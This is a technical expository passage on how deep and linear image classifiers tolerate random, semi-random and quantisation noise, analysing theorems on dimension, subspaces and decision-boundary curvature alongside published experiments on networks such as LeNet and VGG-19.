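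These extremes require a special relationship between w and the noise, and Proposition 2 shows that a weight vector in a random direction is unlikely to have one. Whatever the covariance matrix, the average of ‖√Σ w‖² over random directions of a unit vector w is 1/d, so the factor is typically near √d. It varies less when the noise is spread over more directions. Suppose d = 10,000 and the noise affects only 1,000 pixels, all equally. The proposition guarantees a factor between 71 and 122 with a probability of about 97 per cent, and an exact calculation gives a factor between 96 and 104 in about 95 per cent of cases. If the noise lies along a single line, the factor varies as widely as the step along a random line in the previous section.

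### Are learned weights randomly oriented?

A trained weight vector w cannot be random relative to the data, because a random w would hardly separate the classes. The class means would typically be separated along w by only about 1/√d of their distance. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) nevertheless uses a randomly directed w to present high dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples. If w were independent of the input x, then x would typically lie only ‖x‖/√d from a hyperplane through the origin. Franceschi and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that w has no particular relationship to the pixels or to the noise.

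They tested the assumption for pixels on a linear classifier that separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84 per cent accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, they searched for the smallest radius at which 1.5 per cent of random points in the ℓp ball changed the label. They compared it with the estimate

0.72 √d (Γ((2p − 1)/(2(p − 1))) / √π)^(1 − 1/p) × distance,

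which replaces the actual weights by the random-direction formula. They fitted the constant 0.72 to the measurements, and report that the estimate was remarkably accurate for all the values of p.

Theorem 1 holds for every linear classifier, so the experiment could not have contradicted it. The experiment does test whether a formula for random weights also works for trained weights, but fitting the constant can hide a difference between the two. For ℓ∞ noise at this failure rate, an exact calculation for a random direction gives a ratio of 0.64√d, while the fitted estimate gives 0.41√d. If the measurements were close to the estimate, the trained weights must have been concentrated in fewer pixels than random weights would be. This is plausible because the edges of the digit images are nearly always blank.

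Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found similar evidence in deep networks. The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across networks trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. Gradients with independent random entries of equal variance would produce this pattern, but so would gradients with any other degree of concentration, as long as it was the same across networks.

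Weights spread evenly over the pixels can still form a smooth pattern that matches correlated noise. Tanay and Griffin observed that the weights of linear classifiers for 3s and 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. This pattern is mostly broad light and dark areas, which a random direction would not produce.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether deep networks are more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), and measured the distance to the boundary when perturbations are confined to a narrow band of frequencies. For a linear classifier this distance is |f(x)|/‖w_S‖, where w_S is the part of w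 in the band, so a short distance means that much of w lies in that band.

For networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distances were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they varied less with frequency. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the short distances for digits and ImageNet largely moved to the high frequencies, so the pattern came mostly from the data, not the architecture. The differences disappeared in a random basis. The formula predicts this, because random subspaces of equal dimension contain similar shares of any weight vector. Tests with spherical noise therefore cannot show whether a classifier is especially sensitive to some natural kind of noise.

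The effect on noise tolerance could be substantial. Suppose d = 10,000 and the lowest quarter of the frequencies contains 90 per cent of the squared length of w. The factor is then about 53 for noise confined to those frequencies, 274 for noise confined to the rest, and 100 for noise in all directions. If the noise occupies only the 100 broadest patterns and these contain half of the squared length, the factor falls to 14. Haze and uneven lighting are closer to this last case than to independent noise in every pixel.

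Franceschi and colleagues found a departure in the opposite direction. They added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much noise VGG-19 tolerated at a failure rate of 15 per cent. For a typical orientation, their theory predicts a tolerance between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary. Most images roughly fit this range, but some with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit. They suggest that the orientation is not random here, because white pixels often belong to the background. If the boundary is nearly flat, a ratio above 2√d means that the noisy pixels carry less than a quarter of the squared weight that a random direction would give them. The network's output would then depend little on the background, so noise there would do less harm than the random-orientation estimate predicts.

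## Semi-random noise, the worst perturbation in a random subspace

The harm that uneven noise does to a linear classifier depends on how much of the weight vector w lies in the directions the noise favours. Similarly, an adversary who can change the input only in some directions is limited by how much of w lies in those directions. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues analysed the case where the directions are random, which they called semi-random noise. The random subspace S consists of all linear combinations of m independent random directions. The adversary knows the classifier and chooses the shortest perturbation in S that changes the label.

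The term has a different meaning in the theory of algorithms, where it describes inputs to a computational problem that are produced partly at random and partly by an adversary. For example, a network with two hidden communities is generated at random, and an adversary then adds links within the communities and removes links between them. These changes should make the communities easier to find, but they can cause an algorithm to fail if it relies on the statistical regularities of purely random networks. Bounded label noise, also known as Massart noise, also combines randomness with an adversary, who sets the probability that each training input's label is flipped, up to a limit below one half. Massart noise corrupts the labels from which a classifier learns, whereas the noise that Fawzi and colleagues studied changes the inputs of a classifier that has already been trained.

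### Why the factor is √(d/m)

For two classes, the shortest label-changing perturbation in a given subspace, r_S*, points along w_S, the projection of w onto S, and has length |f(x)|/‖w_S‖. The distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so

‖r_S*‖ / ‖r*‖ = ‖w‖ / ‖w_S‖.

The rest of the proof estimates how much of a vector's length remains after projection onto a random subspace. Only the orientation of w relative to S matters, so we can fix S as the span of the first m coordinate axes and replace w/‖w‖ with a random unit vector y. The squared length of the projection is then y₁² + … + y_m². Each square averages 1/d, as in the argument for random noise, so their sum averages m/d. The projection therefore keeps about √(m/d) of the length of w, and the adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary.

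To find how far a particular subspace can depart from this average, Fawzi and colleagues use an estimate from a proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. That lemma states that a random projection onto surprisingly few dimensions nearly preserves the distances among a set of points, apart from a common scale factor. According to the estimate, the probability that the squared length falls below βm/d, for β less than 1, is at most

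(β e^(1−β))^(m/2).

The same bound applies to the probability that it exceeds βm/d, for β greater than 1. Since β e^(1−β) is less than 1 except at β = 1, large departures from m/d become exponentially unlikely as m grows.

It remains to choose β so that each probability is at most some small δ, which requires β e^(1−β) ≤ δ^(2/m). On the upper side, β = 1 + 2z + 2z² with z = √(ln(1/δ)/m) is large enough, because e^(2z) is never less than 1 + 2z + 2z². On the lower side, two values work. The first, δ^(2/m)/e, is always positive but never exceeds 1/e. The second, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))), approaches 1 as m grows but is negative when m is small. The proof uses whichever is larger. The reciprocals of these limits are the constants in Theorem 1:

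- ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),
- ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

The theorem states that

√ζ₁ √(d/m) ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S*‖ ≤ √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖

with a probability of more than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where L is the number of classes. For a single pair of classes, the proof gives the better probability 1 − 2δ. Neither constant depends on d, and the theorem assumes nothing about the data or the classifier's accuracy.

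### The constants in numbers

The table gives the theorem's multipliers, √ζ₁ and √ζ₂, for δ = 0.05. For two classes, the needed length lies between the two limits in at least 90 per cent of draws. The last column shows the range containing the middle 90 per cent of draws, calculated from the exact distribution of the projection.

| Dimension m of the subspace | √(d/m) for d = 10,000 | Theorem's multipliers | Exact multipliers |
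|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.31 to 33 | 0.51 to 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.61 to 2.2 | 0.74 to 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.84 to 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 0.90 to 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.95 to 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.04 |

With 250 dimensions, √(d/m) is already a good prediction for almost every subspace. For a single line, the theorem's upper limit is about twice the exact limit.

The probability is over the random choice of subspace, not over inputs. For a two-class linear classifier, the ratio ‖w‖/‖w_S‖ is the same for every input, so a single draw fixes it for the whole dataset. If an adversary controls one random subspace, a good or bad draw therefore affects its attacks on every input. Experiments usually draw a new subspace for each image, which averages out the variation between draws.

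### What many classes do to the guarantee

With δ = 0.05, the stated probability 1 − 2(L + 1)δ is zero for nine classes and negative for ten, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a classifier of the ten digits. For 1,000 classes, as in the usual ImageNet task, the probability is positive only if δ is below about 0.0005.

The requirement has little effect on the bounds when m is large, because δ enters the constants mainly through its logarithm. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. If the random subspace has 1 per cent as many, setting δ = 0.00005 gives a probability of about 90 per cent for 1,000 classes, and the multipliers are 0.92 and 1.09. The adversary then needs a perturbation between 9.2 and 10.9 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random line, the same δ raises the upper multiplier to about 33,000.

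Only the lower limit becomes less certain as the number of classes grows. An adversary can change the label by reaching the boundary with the nearest class, so the upper limit fails with probability at most δ regardless of the number of classes. The lower limit has to hold for every class, since the random subspace might line up with any of the weight differences. Together, the failure probabilities add up to at most Lδ, about half of what the theorem allows. A classifier with 1,000 classes is therefore as certain to be vulnerable to semi-random noise as one with two, but the guarantee that shorter perturbations fail is weaker.

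### When is ten times the distance still small?

An adversary confined to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions still needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. This perturbation makes an angle of about 84 degrees with w, so 99 per cent of its squared length runs parallel to the boundary and does not help to cross it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers remain vulnerable to noise that is "mostly random and only mildly adversarial".

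We can also turn the relation around. If Δ is the distance to the boundary and the adversary can afford a perturbation of length s, the number of random dimensions needed is about

m = d (Δ/s)².

Twice the minimum length requires a quarter of the dimensions, and five times requires 4 per cent.

Whether ten times the distance is small depends on the distance itself, which the theorem does not give. By the earlier estimates, ten times the distance is 3 per cent of the image's norm for VGG-19, which may well go unnoticed in a detailed photograph. For LeNet it is twice the norm, which would hide the digit.

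Adversarial training can make the same difference. Paiton and colleagues report that perturbations of length 0.1 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95 to 51 per cent. An adversarially trained network still had an accuracy of 65 per cent at length 0.5 and 36 per cent at length 1. Half of the correctly classified images were therefore within about 0.1 of the boundary in the first network and about 0.8 in the second. Perturbations ten times as long would typically change brightness by about 5 steps out of 255 for the first network and 37 for the second. The first change is hard to see and the second is obvious, even though the ratio to the adversarial perturbation is 10 in both cases.

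The form of the subspace also affects what a viewer sees. In the example with d = 10,000 and a distance of 1, a perturbation from a random subspace of 100 dimensions spreads over the whole image and typically changes each pixel by 0.1. If the adversary instead controls 100 randomly selected pixels and the weights are evenly spread, the required length is again 10, but each of these pixels must change by 1, the whole range from black to white.

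Semi-random noise becomes more visible as the dimension of the subspace falls. Fawzi and colleagues showed a photograph of a cauliflower that a deep network, VGG-F, labelled as an artichoke after a random, a semi-random or an adversarial perturbation. The random noise was plainly visible, and the semi-random noise was much less so, although its subspace had only 10 dimensions and √(d/m) was about 120.

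### How many dimensions does an adversarial example need?

Fawzi and colleagues predicted the length of the shortest perturbation. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how the success rate of an attack of limited length changes with the number of available dimensions. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, a medium-sized one for CIFAR-10 and a large one, ResNet50, for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new subspace, spanned either by random coordinates or by random perpendicular directions. They searched it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps to increase the network's loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the length limit.

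For a fixed subspace dimension m, the success rate rises with the limit s on the perturbation's size. Godfrey and colleagues found that the curves for different values of m nearly coincide once s is rescaled. When s limits the ℓp norm, for p above 1, success depends on the single quantity

s (m/d)^(1/p′),

where p′ is the dual exponent from the previous section. For the ℓ2 norm, this is s√(m/d), which agrees with the 2016 theorem. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is s·m/d, so an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the coordinates must change each of them a hundred times as much. This is the same hundredfold increase as in the example of the 100 pixels.

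They derive the formula from a linear classifier. If the adversary controls a set of coordinates, the required perturbation has an ℓp norm of |f(x)| divided by the ℓp′ norm of the weights on those coordinates. A random set of m coordinates contains on average a share m/d of the sum of |wᵢ|^p′, and taking the p′-th root gives the factor (m/d)^(1/p′). The argument fails for the ℓ1 norm because the adversary changes only the available coordinate with the largest weight, and a random set may miss the few coordinates with large weights. The ℓ1 measurements also departed somewhat from the formula.

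A designer can use the formula to estimate the risk from an adversary who controls only some of a system's inputs, given the risk from one who controls them all. If an adversary can change 50 of 500 inputs, their success rate with ℓ2 perturbations of length s should be close to that of an adversary who can change all 500 but is limited to length 0.32s. This assumes that the 50 inputs are as influential as a random selection would be. If they come from one especially informative sensor, the estimated success rate is too low.

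Godfrey and colleagues also report that success on ImageNet drops significantly only when the adversary controls less than about 10 per cent of the dimensions. Their formula contains no such threshold. An adversary can lose most dimensions before its success falls if its perturbation limit is far above what an attack using all dimensions needs, but success falls immediately if the limit is barely sufficient. The 10 per cent figure therefore reflects the perturbation sizes they tested.

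They take the close fit as evidence that adversarial examples come from the locally linear behaviour of networks. The fit does support a linear account of how subspaces compare. But the curve to which all the others rescale, the success rate when every dimension is available, is measured, so the formula does not explain why it rises at such small perturbations, that is, why the boundary is so close.

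Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) address that question by changing d itself. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, they reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which varied the dimension while keeping the content the same. They attacked a range of networks at each size and found that the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as the resolution rose. The attacks could use all d dimensions, so the factor √(d/m) equals 1 in every experiment and cannot be the cause. The study leaves open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

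They also found that forcing a particular wrong label requires only a little more distortion than causing any error, and that this difference shrinks at higher resolution. Confining the adversary to a random subspace should hardly change the relative difference for a linear classifier because, by the proof above, a sufficiently large random subspace multiplies the distance to each class's face by about the same factor, √(d/m).

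### Subspaces that are not random

The relation ‖r_S*‖/‖r*‖ = ‖w‖/‖w_S‖ holds for any subspace S, but the dimension of S reliably predicts this ratio only when S is random. For example, in the 50 by 50 images of vertical and horizontal lines, the changes that keep the sum of the pixels the same form a subspace with 2,499 of the 2,500 dimensions, but none of them can affect the output of the best linear classifier.

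Fawzi and colleagues tested a deep network with perturbations from a structured subspace, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The adversary could use any combination of these copies at any intensity. The subspace had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, so the theorem for random subspaces would predict a perturbation about 15 times as long as the adversarial one. The network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original.

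They acknowledge that this subspace is not random, and suggest that their results still hold approximately when a subspace has similar statistics to a random one. A single image is weak evidence for that, especially without a comparison between the perturbation's length and the predicted factor of 15. The words consist of connected strokes, so they contain more broad patterns than random noise. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to be most sensitive to broad patterns, so the words may have given the adversary more useful directions than a random subspace would. The demonstration does show that a perturbation can contain a readable message, be faint enough to escape notice, and still change the label.

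Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, used a subspace's alignment with the classifier instead of its dimension. They measured alignment by α, the share of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace. The gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest, and for a linear classifier it is w. If the boundary is flat, the shortest adversarial perturbation within the subspace is exactly 1/α times as long as the shortest one in the full space. A random subspace of dimension m has α close to √(m/d), while a subspace perpendicular to the gradient has α = 0.

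An adversary can do much better by learning which directions matter. Suppose we compute the gradient directions for many inputs and find the m perpendicular directions that capture most of their variation. If these directions account for a share q of it, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the subspace has an alignment below α for at most a fraction

(1 − q) / (1 − α²)

of inputs. For example, if 10 directions account for 80 per cent of the variation, the subspace keeps at least half of the gradient's length for 73 per cent of inputs or more. Where the boundary is flat, a perturbation of twice the minimum length is then enough. A random subspace of the same dimension would require about 32 times the minimum when d = 10,000. In their experiments, which included a network trained to tell 0s from 8s, a single direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other. The share of new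 images that they could fool by moving along it rose quickly with the length of the step.

In practice, an attack can succeed without access to a network's weights by changing about 1 per cent of the dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, which succeeded more than 98.6 per cent of the time on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 randomly selected coordinates out of about 150,000.

For a single image, the most useful subspace may have very few dimensions. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, approximate a network by a linear function near the image. The shortest perturbation is then a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. They extend the argument to multi-step attacks, since each step also lies in such a subspace. However, the gradients of a nonlinear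 network change between steps, so the final perturbation can lie outside the first step's subspace.

Paiton and colleagues found many more useful directions than this approximation allows. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. The later directions were not much worse than the first. In the ordinary network, perturbations of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 2 per cent along the first direction and 10 per cent along the tenth. The boundary also stayed close between these directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as the subspace became larger.

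A linear classifier with ten classes could not produce this result. Each image has at most nine competing classes, so the weight differences between them and the assigned class span at most nine dimensions. An exact search would cover all of these dimensions in nine steps, and every remaining direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. Paiton and colleagues used only an approximate search, but 50 successful directions suggest that the boundary of a deep network bends towards the image in many directions that would be harmless if the boundary were flat.

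## How flat a deep network's decision boundary must be

The factors √d and √(d/m) are derived for a flat boundary, but a deep network's boundary bends. Random noise must be hundreds of times longer than the shortest distance to the boundary before it crosses, so even a slight bend can matter over that length. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues worked out how much the boundary can bend while the linear relations still hold. The limit depends on the ratio between the input's distance to the boundary and the radius of the boundary's tightest bend.

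### Curvature from inscribed balls

Fawzi and colleagues consider two classes at a time. The boundary between them is the set of inputs where the classifier gives both classes the same score. At each point on this boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the point and lies entirely inside that side's class region. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius of all these balls.

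Balls of any size fit against a hyperplane, so its curvature is zero. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R.

This definition can give a positive κ even when the boundary is flat. Suppose a classifier gives one label to inputs between two parallel hyperplanes and the other label to inputs outside them. A ball between the hyperplanes can have a radius of at most half the gap, so κ is 2 divided by the gap. A long noise vector could carry an input across both hyperplanes into a region with its original label, and a purely local measure of bending would not account for this.

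The classes must be taken in pairs because, with three or more classes, the full boundary has corners even for a linear classifier. The region that receives one label is a polyhedron, and no ball inside it can touch one of its edges, so the curvature of the full boundary would be infinite.

### Comparing a curve with its tangent

Let Δ be the distance from the input to the boundary, and let x* be the nearest boundary point. The hyperplane tangent to the boundary at x* is the boundary of a linear classifier, so the linear theorem applies to it. In a random subspace of dimension m, the shortest perturbation that reaches this hyperplane makes an angle θ with the direct path to x*. This perturbation has length Δ/cos θ, and cos θ is close to √(m/d).

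By the time this perturbation reaches the tangent hyperplane, it has moved sideways by Δ tan θ. A circle of radius 1/κ that touches the hyperplane at x* has by then separated from it by about ½κ(Δ tan θ)². As a fraction of Δ, this gap is

½ κΔ tan²θ.

Since tan²θ is about d/m, the bend starts to matter when κΔ is comparable to m/d.

Fawzi and colleagues use two balls to extend this calculation to boundaries of any shape. By the definition of κ, a ball of radius 1/κ fits inside the other class's region and touches x*. Any perturbation that reaches this ball changes the label, so the length needed to reach it is an upper limit on the length needed to change the label. A ball of the same radius fits on the input's own side, and a perturbation must leave that ball to change the label, so the length needed to leave it is a lower limit. They also show that, within a given subspace, the shortest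 perturbation to a sphere points the same way as the shortest perturbation to its tangent hyperplane, so a calculation in two dimensions is enough.

The table gives the exact results for a spherical boundary and m = d/100. A flat boundary would require a perturbation of length 10Δ.

| κΔ | Radius of the sphere | Length needed if the boundary curves away from the input | Length needed if it wraps around the input |
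|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 5,000Δ | 10.1Δ | 9.9Δ |
| 0.002 | 500Δ | 11.3Δ | 9.2Δ |
| 0.005 | 200Δ | 18.4Δ | 8.3Δ |
| 0.05 | 20Δ | never reaches it | 4.6Δ |

In the last row, nearly every random subspace of this dimension misses the other class's ball. This happens once κΔ exceeds about half of m/d, so no general upper limit is possible without a condition on the curvature.

Theorem 2 uses the condition

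κΔ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂d),

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the constants from the linear theorem for semi-random noise. If the condition holds, then with probability greater than 1 − 4δ the ratio of the semi-random perturbation's length to Δ lies between

(1 − 0.625 κΔζ₂d/m) √ζ₁ √(d/m)

and

(1 + 2.25 κΔζ₂d/m) √ζ₂ √(d/m).

When κ is zero, both brackets equal 1 and the result reduces to the linear case. At the largest curvature the condition allows, they equal 0.875 and 1.45. These values are conservative, as the factors for a sphere are 0.92 and 1.13 (second row of the table).

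Corollary 1 extends the theorem to L classes, with fixed factors of 0.875 and 1.45. The curvature condition applies only to classes whose boundary with the assigned class lies within 1.45√ζ₂√(d/m) times the distance to the nearest boundary. A class farther away cannot determine the result, because a perturbation long enough to reach it will almost certainly have reached the nearest class already. A class that shares no boundary with the assigned class is infinitely far away, so if it were included, no curvature above zero could satisfy the condition.

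### What the condition demands

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. With δ = 0.05 and m = d/100, ζ₂ is about 1.1 and the condition requires κΔ to be at most about 0.002, so the boundary's tightest bend must have a radius at least 550 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For two classes, the theorem guarantees that, with 80 per cent probability, the adversary needs a perturbation between 8.4 and 15.2 times that distance. The linear theorem gives a range of 9.6 to 10.5.

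For a single random line, m = 1 and ζ₂ rises to about 1,090. The condition becomes κΔ ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 800 million times its distance from the image. Fawzi and colleagues' 2015 estimate for VGG-19 put that distance at 0.3 per cent of the image's norm, or about 0.6 for a mid-grey image of this size. The required radius is then more than a million times the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Such a boundary would be indistinguishable from a hyperplane across the whole space of possible images.

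The condition is this strict partly because the theorem has to cover the rare lines that run almost parallel to the boundary in order to hold with its stated probability. If we consider only the half of all lines that reach the tangent hyperplane soonest, the same argument requires κΔ to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times less strict but still very demanding.

More classes require a smaller δ, because Corollary 1 holds with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. At δ = 0.05, this bound is already zero for three classes. For 1,000 classes and a probability of 90 per cent, δ must be 0.000025. This lowers the limit on κΔ only slightly for m = d/100, from 0.0018 to 0.0017, but lowers it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a single line.

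The theorem is therefore most useful for subspaces with many dimensions. For purely random noise, the original puzzle, it applies only to boundaries that are effectively flat.

### Boundaries with kinks

Many deep networks cannot satisfy the condition. VGG-19, like most image networks of its time, uses the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The network's scores are therefore piecewise linear, and its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes the curvature of such a boundary as "everywhere either zero or undefined". Under the inscribed-ball definition, a single kink makes κ infinite, because no ball fits into the kink's narrow side.

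Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature condition with one that permits kinks. They call a boundary locally approximately flat at an input if it lies between two parallel hyperplanes near that input. These hyperplanes are parallel to one through the nearest boundary point, and lie at distances (1 − γ)Δ and (1 + γ)Δ from the input. Within a ball of radius η around the input, every point on the input's side of the closer hyperplane must have the input's label, and every point beyond the farther one must have a different label. The boundary can have any shape between the two hyperplanes. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat inside the ball, and if η is also infinite, the classifier is linear.

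The proof of Theorem 3 treats the two copies as the boundaries of two linear classifiers. Noise that stays on the near side of the first copy cannot change the label, and noise that passes the second must change it. For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, the linear theorem then gives

(1 − γ) ζ₁(ε) F ≤ tolerated noise / distance ≤ (1 + γ) ζ₂(ε) F,

where ζ₁(ε), ζ₂(ε) and F are the quantities in Franceschi and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers. F now depends on the gradient of the score at the nearest boundary point, which takes the place of the weight vector. (At a kink, where there is no gradient, a vector perpendicular to the chosen hyperplane will do.) The radius η must be at least as large as the upper limit on the tolerated noise.

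Theorem 4 is the corresponding result for Gaussian noise. A Gaussian noise vector is occasionally long enough to leave the ball, and the proof reserves half of the failure rate ε for this. The constants for linear classifiers therefore apply at ε/2 in the lower limit and 3ε/2 in the upper limit, and ε must be below one sixth. The ball must also be larger by a factor of 1 + 8 Tr(Σ²) ln(4/ε), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and Tr(Σ²) is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If the noise is equally strong in k directions and absent from the others, Tr(Σ²) is 1/k. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the factor is about 1.05 for 1,000 directions and 49 for one, because the length of the noise varies much more in one direction.

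For a photograph with 150,528 dimensions and a flat boundary, the tolerated length of random noise at a failure rate of 1 per cent is 167Δ. If the boundary is only locally approximately flat, with γ = 0.1, the same argument gives a range of 150Δ to 184Δ. The boundary must then stay within 0.1Δ of the hyperplane out to a radius of 184Δ. If it bends equally in every direction, κΔ can be at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶. This condition is almost 5,000 times looser than that of Theorem 2 for a single line, and the shape of the boundary beyond the 184Δ radius no longer matters.

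The flatness condition is still very strict, because it applies to every point in the ball, including the few an adversary would choose. Real networks probably violate it, since Paiton and colleagues found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around CIFAR-10 images in which the boundary is nearly as close as at its nearest point. All but the first of these directions run parallel to the tangent hyperplane at that point. If the boundary were approximately flat, moving a long way in those directions would not change the label.

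Franceschi and colleagues point out that their results still hold if the condition is met only with high probability. Fifty directions out of 3,072 account for a tiny part of random noise, so the same networks can meet this weaker condition. But the weaker condition explains less, because it assumes that for nearly all noise vectors the label depends only on how far the noise moves the input towards one hyperplane, which is close to what the theorem was meant to prove. It is useful for making predictions, since we can calculate the effect of many kinds of noise from one measured distance and then check the result.

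### Tests of semi-random noise

Fawzi and colleagues tested the factor √(d/m) on four deep networks in 2016. For each network, they used 1,000 test images, each with its own random subspace. They searched the subspace for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then divided its length by √(d/m) times the estimated distance to the boundary. This ratio should be 1 if the linear relation holds. The table shows its mean and standard deviation over the images. The last column gives the values that chance alone would produce with a flat boundary, two classes and m/d = 1/100, calculated from the distribution of random projections.

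| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Flat boundary, 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.33 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.14 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
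| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

Every mean ratio is between 1.00 and 1.10. At m/d = 1/100, the subspace for the digits has only about eight dimensions, and the random choice of subspace explains nearly all the variation between images. The subspaces for the two large networks have about 1,500 dimensions, so a flat boundary would give almost the same ratio for every image. The measured spread is three to four times larger than a flat boundary would give, and the mean is 4 per cent higher.

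A boundary that curves slightly away from the images would raise the mean. By the formula for the gap between a curve and its tangent, an excess of 4 per cent at m/d = 1/100 corresponds to κΔ of about 0.0008, which is within the limit set by Theorem 2. But the excess should then shrink in proportion to d/m, to about 0.6 per cent at m/d = 1/16, where the measured value is 2 per cent. Simple curvature of this kind therefore does not fully explain the excess. The search may also end slightly farther from the true minimum when it has fewer dimensions.

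Fawzi and colleagues concluded from the close agreement that the boundaries of these networks have limited curvature. However, the factor √(d/m) can hold when the theorem's condition is not met, and whenever it holds for a network with kinks, the condition is not met. Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate κ because it is so difficult to compute in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary for three networks, each in a plane containing the adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The curves were almost straight except where the boundaries of two classes met. In one network, the curvature in the drawings was low enough to satisfy the condition for a subspace with a thousandth of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the curvature in the theorem. A random direction is unlikely to lie close to any direction in which the boundary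 bends sharply, so such drawings tend to make the boundary look flatter than κ would.

### Tests of random noise

Franceschi and colleagues tested VGG-19 with noise from ℓp balls on 200 ImageNet photographs, using a failure rate of 1.5 per cent. For their prediction, they used the estimate they had fitted to a linear classifier for handwritten digits, including the constant 0.72. They report that it was also accurate for VGG-19 at every value of p they tested. This test is more demanding than the one on digits because the constant came from a different classifier and a different dataset.

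For ordinary ℓ2 noise, the estimate is 0.51√d times the distance to the boundary, or about 198 times for these photographs. An exactly flat boundary would give 0.46√d, or 179 times. The agreement therefore shows that VGG-19 responds to random noise much as a linear classifier would, but not that its boundary is exactly flat.

They next applied the estimate to quantisation, which stores an image with fewer brightness levels. Rounding to widely spaced levels changes each pixel by up to half the gap between them. If these changes behave like independent random noise, the largest gap that usually preserves the label is

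0.81 √d × (ℓ∞ distance to the boundary),

which is about 315 times the ℓ∞ distance for a photograph of this size. Consider an image whose label an adversary can change by moving every pixel by a tenth of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. The formula allows a gap of about 32 steps, so eight levels, or 3 bits per colour channel, are enough. The adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is so small that saving the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase it.

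Franceschi and colleagues compared the formula with the actual number of bits needed for 8,000 ImageNet photographs and found it a good approximation. Most images kept their label even under heavy quantisation, such as to 3 bits, which obviously distorted them. The formula cannot hold for images much farther from the boundary. At an ℓ∞ distance of one brightness step, it would allow a gap of 315 steps, more than the whole range from black to white. Rounding errors that large depend strongly on the picture and no longer behave like independent noise.

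The clearest departures came from the earlier experiment with Gaussian noise in nearly white pixels, where some of the 30,000 photographs exceeded the predicted maximum of 2√d times the distance to the boundary. That maximum is rounded. At the failure rate of 15 per cent, the constants for linear classifiers give a range of 0.51√d to 1.74√d for a typical orientation. Theorem 4, which applies to deep networks, gives 0.44√d to 2.37√d even when γ is zero. A ratio slightly above 2√d is therefore compatible with a flat boundary and a typical orientation, and only larger ratios need to be explained by the network's weak response to white backgrounds.

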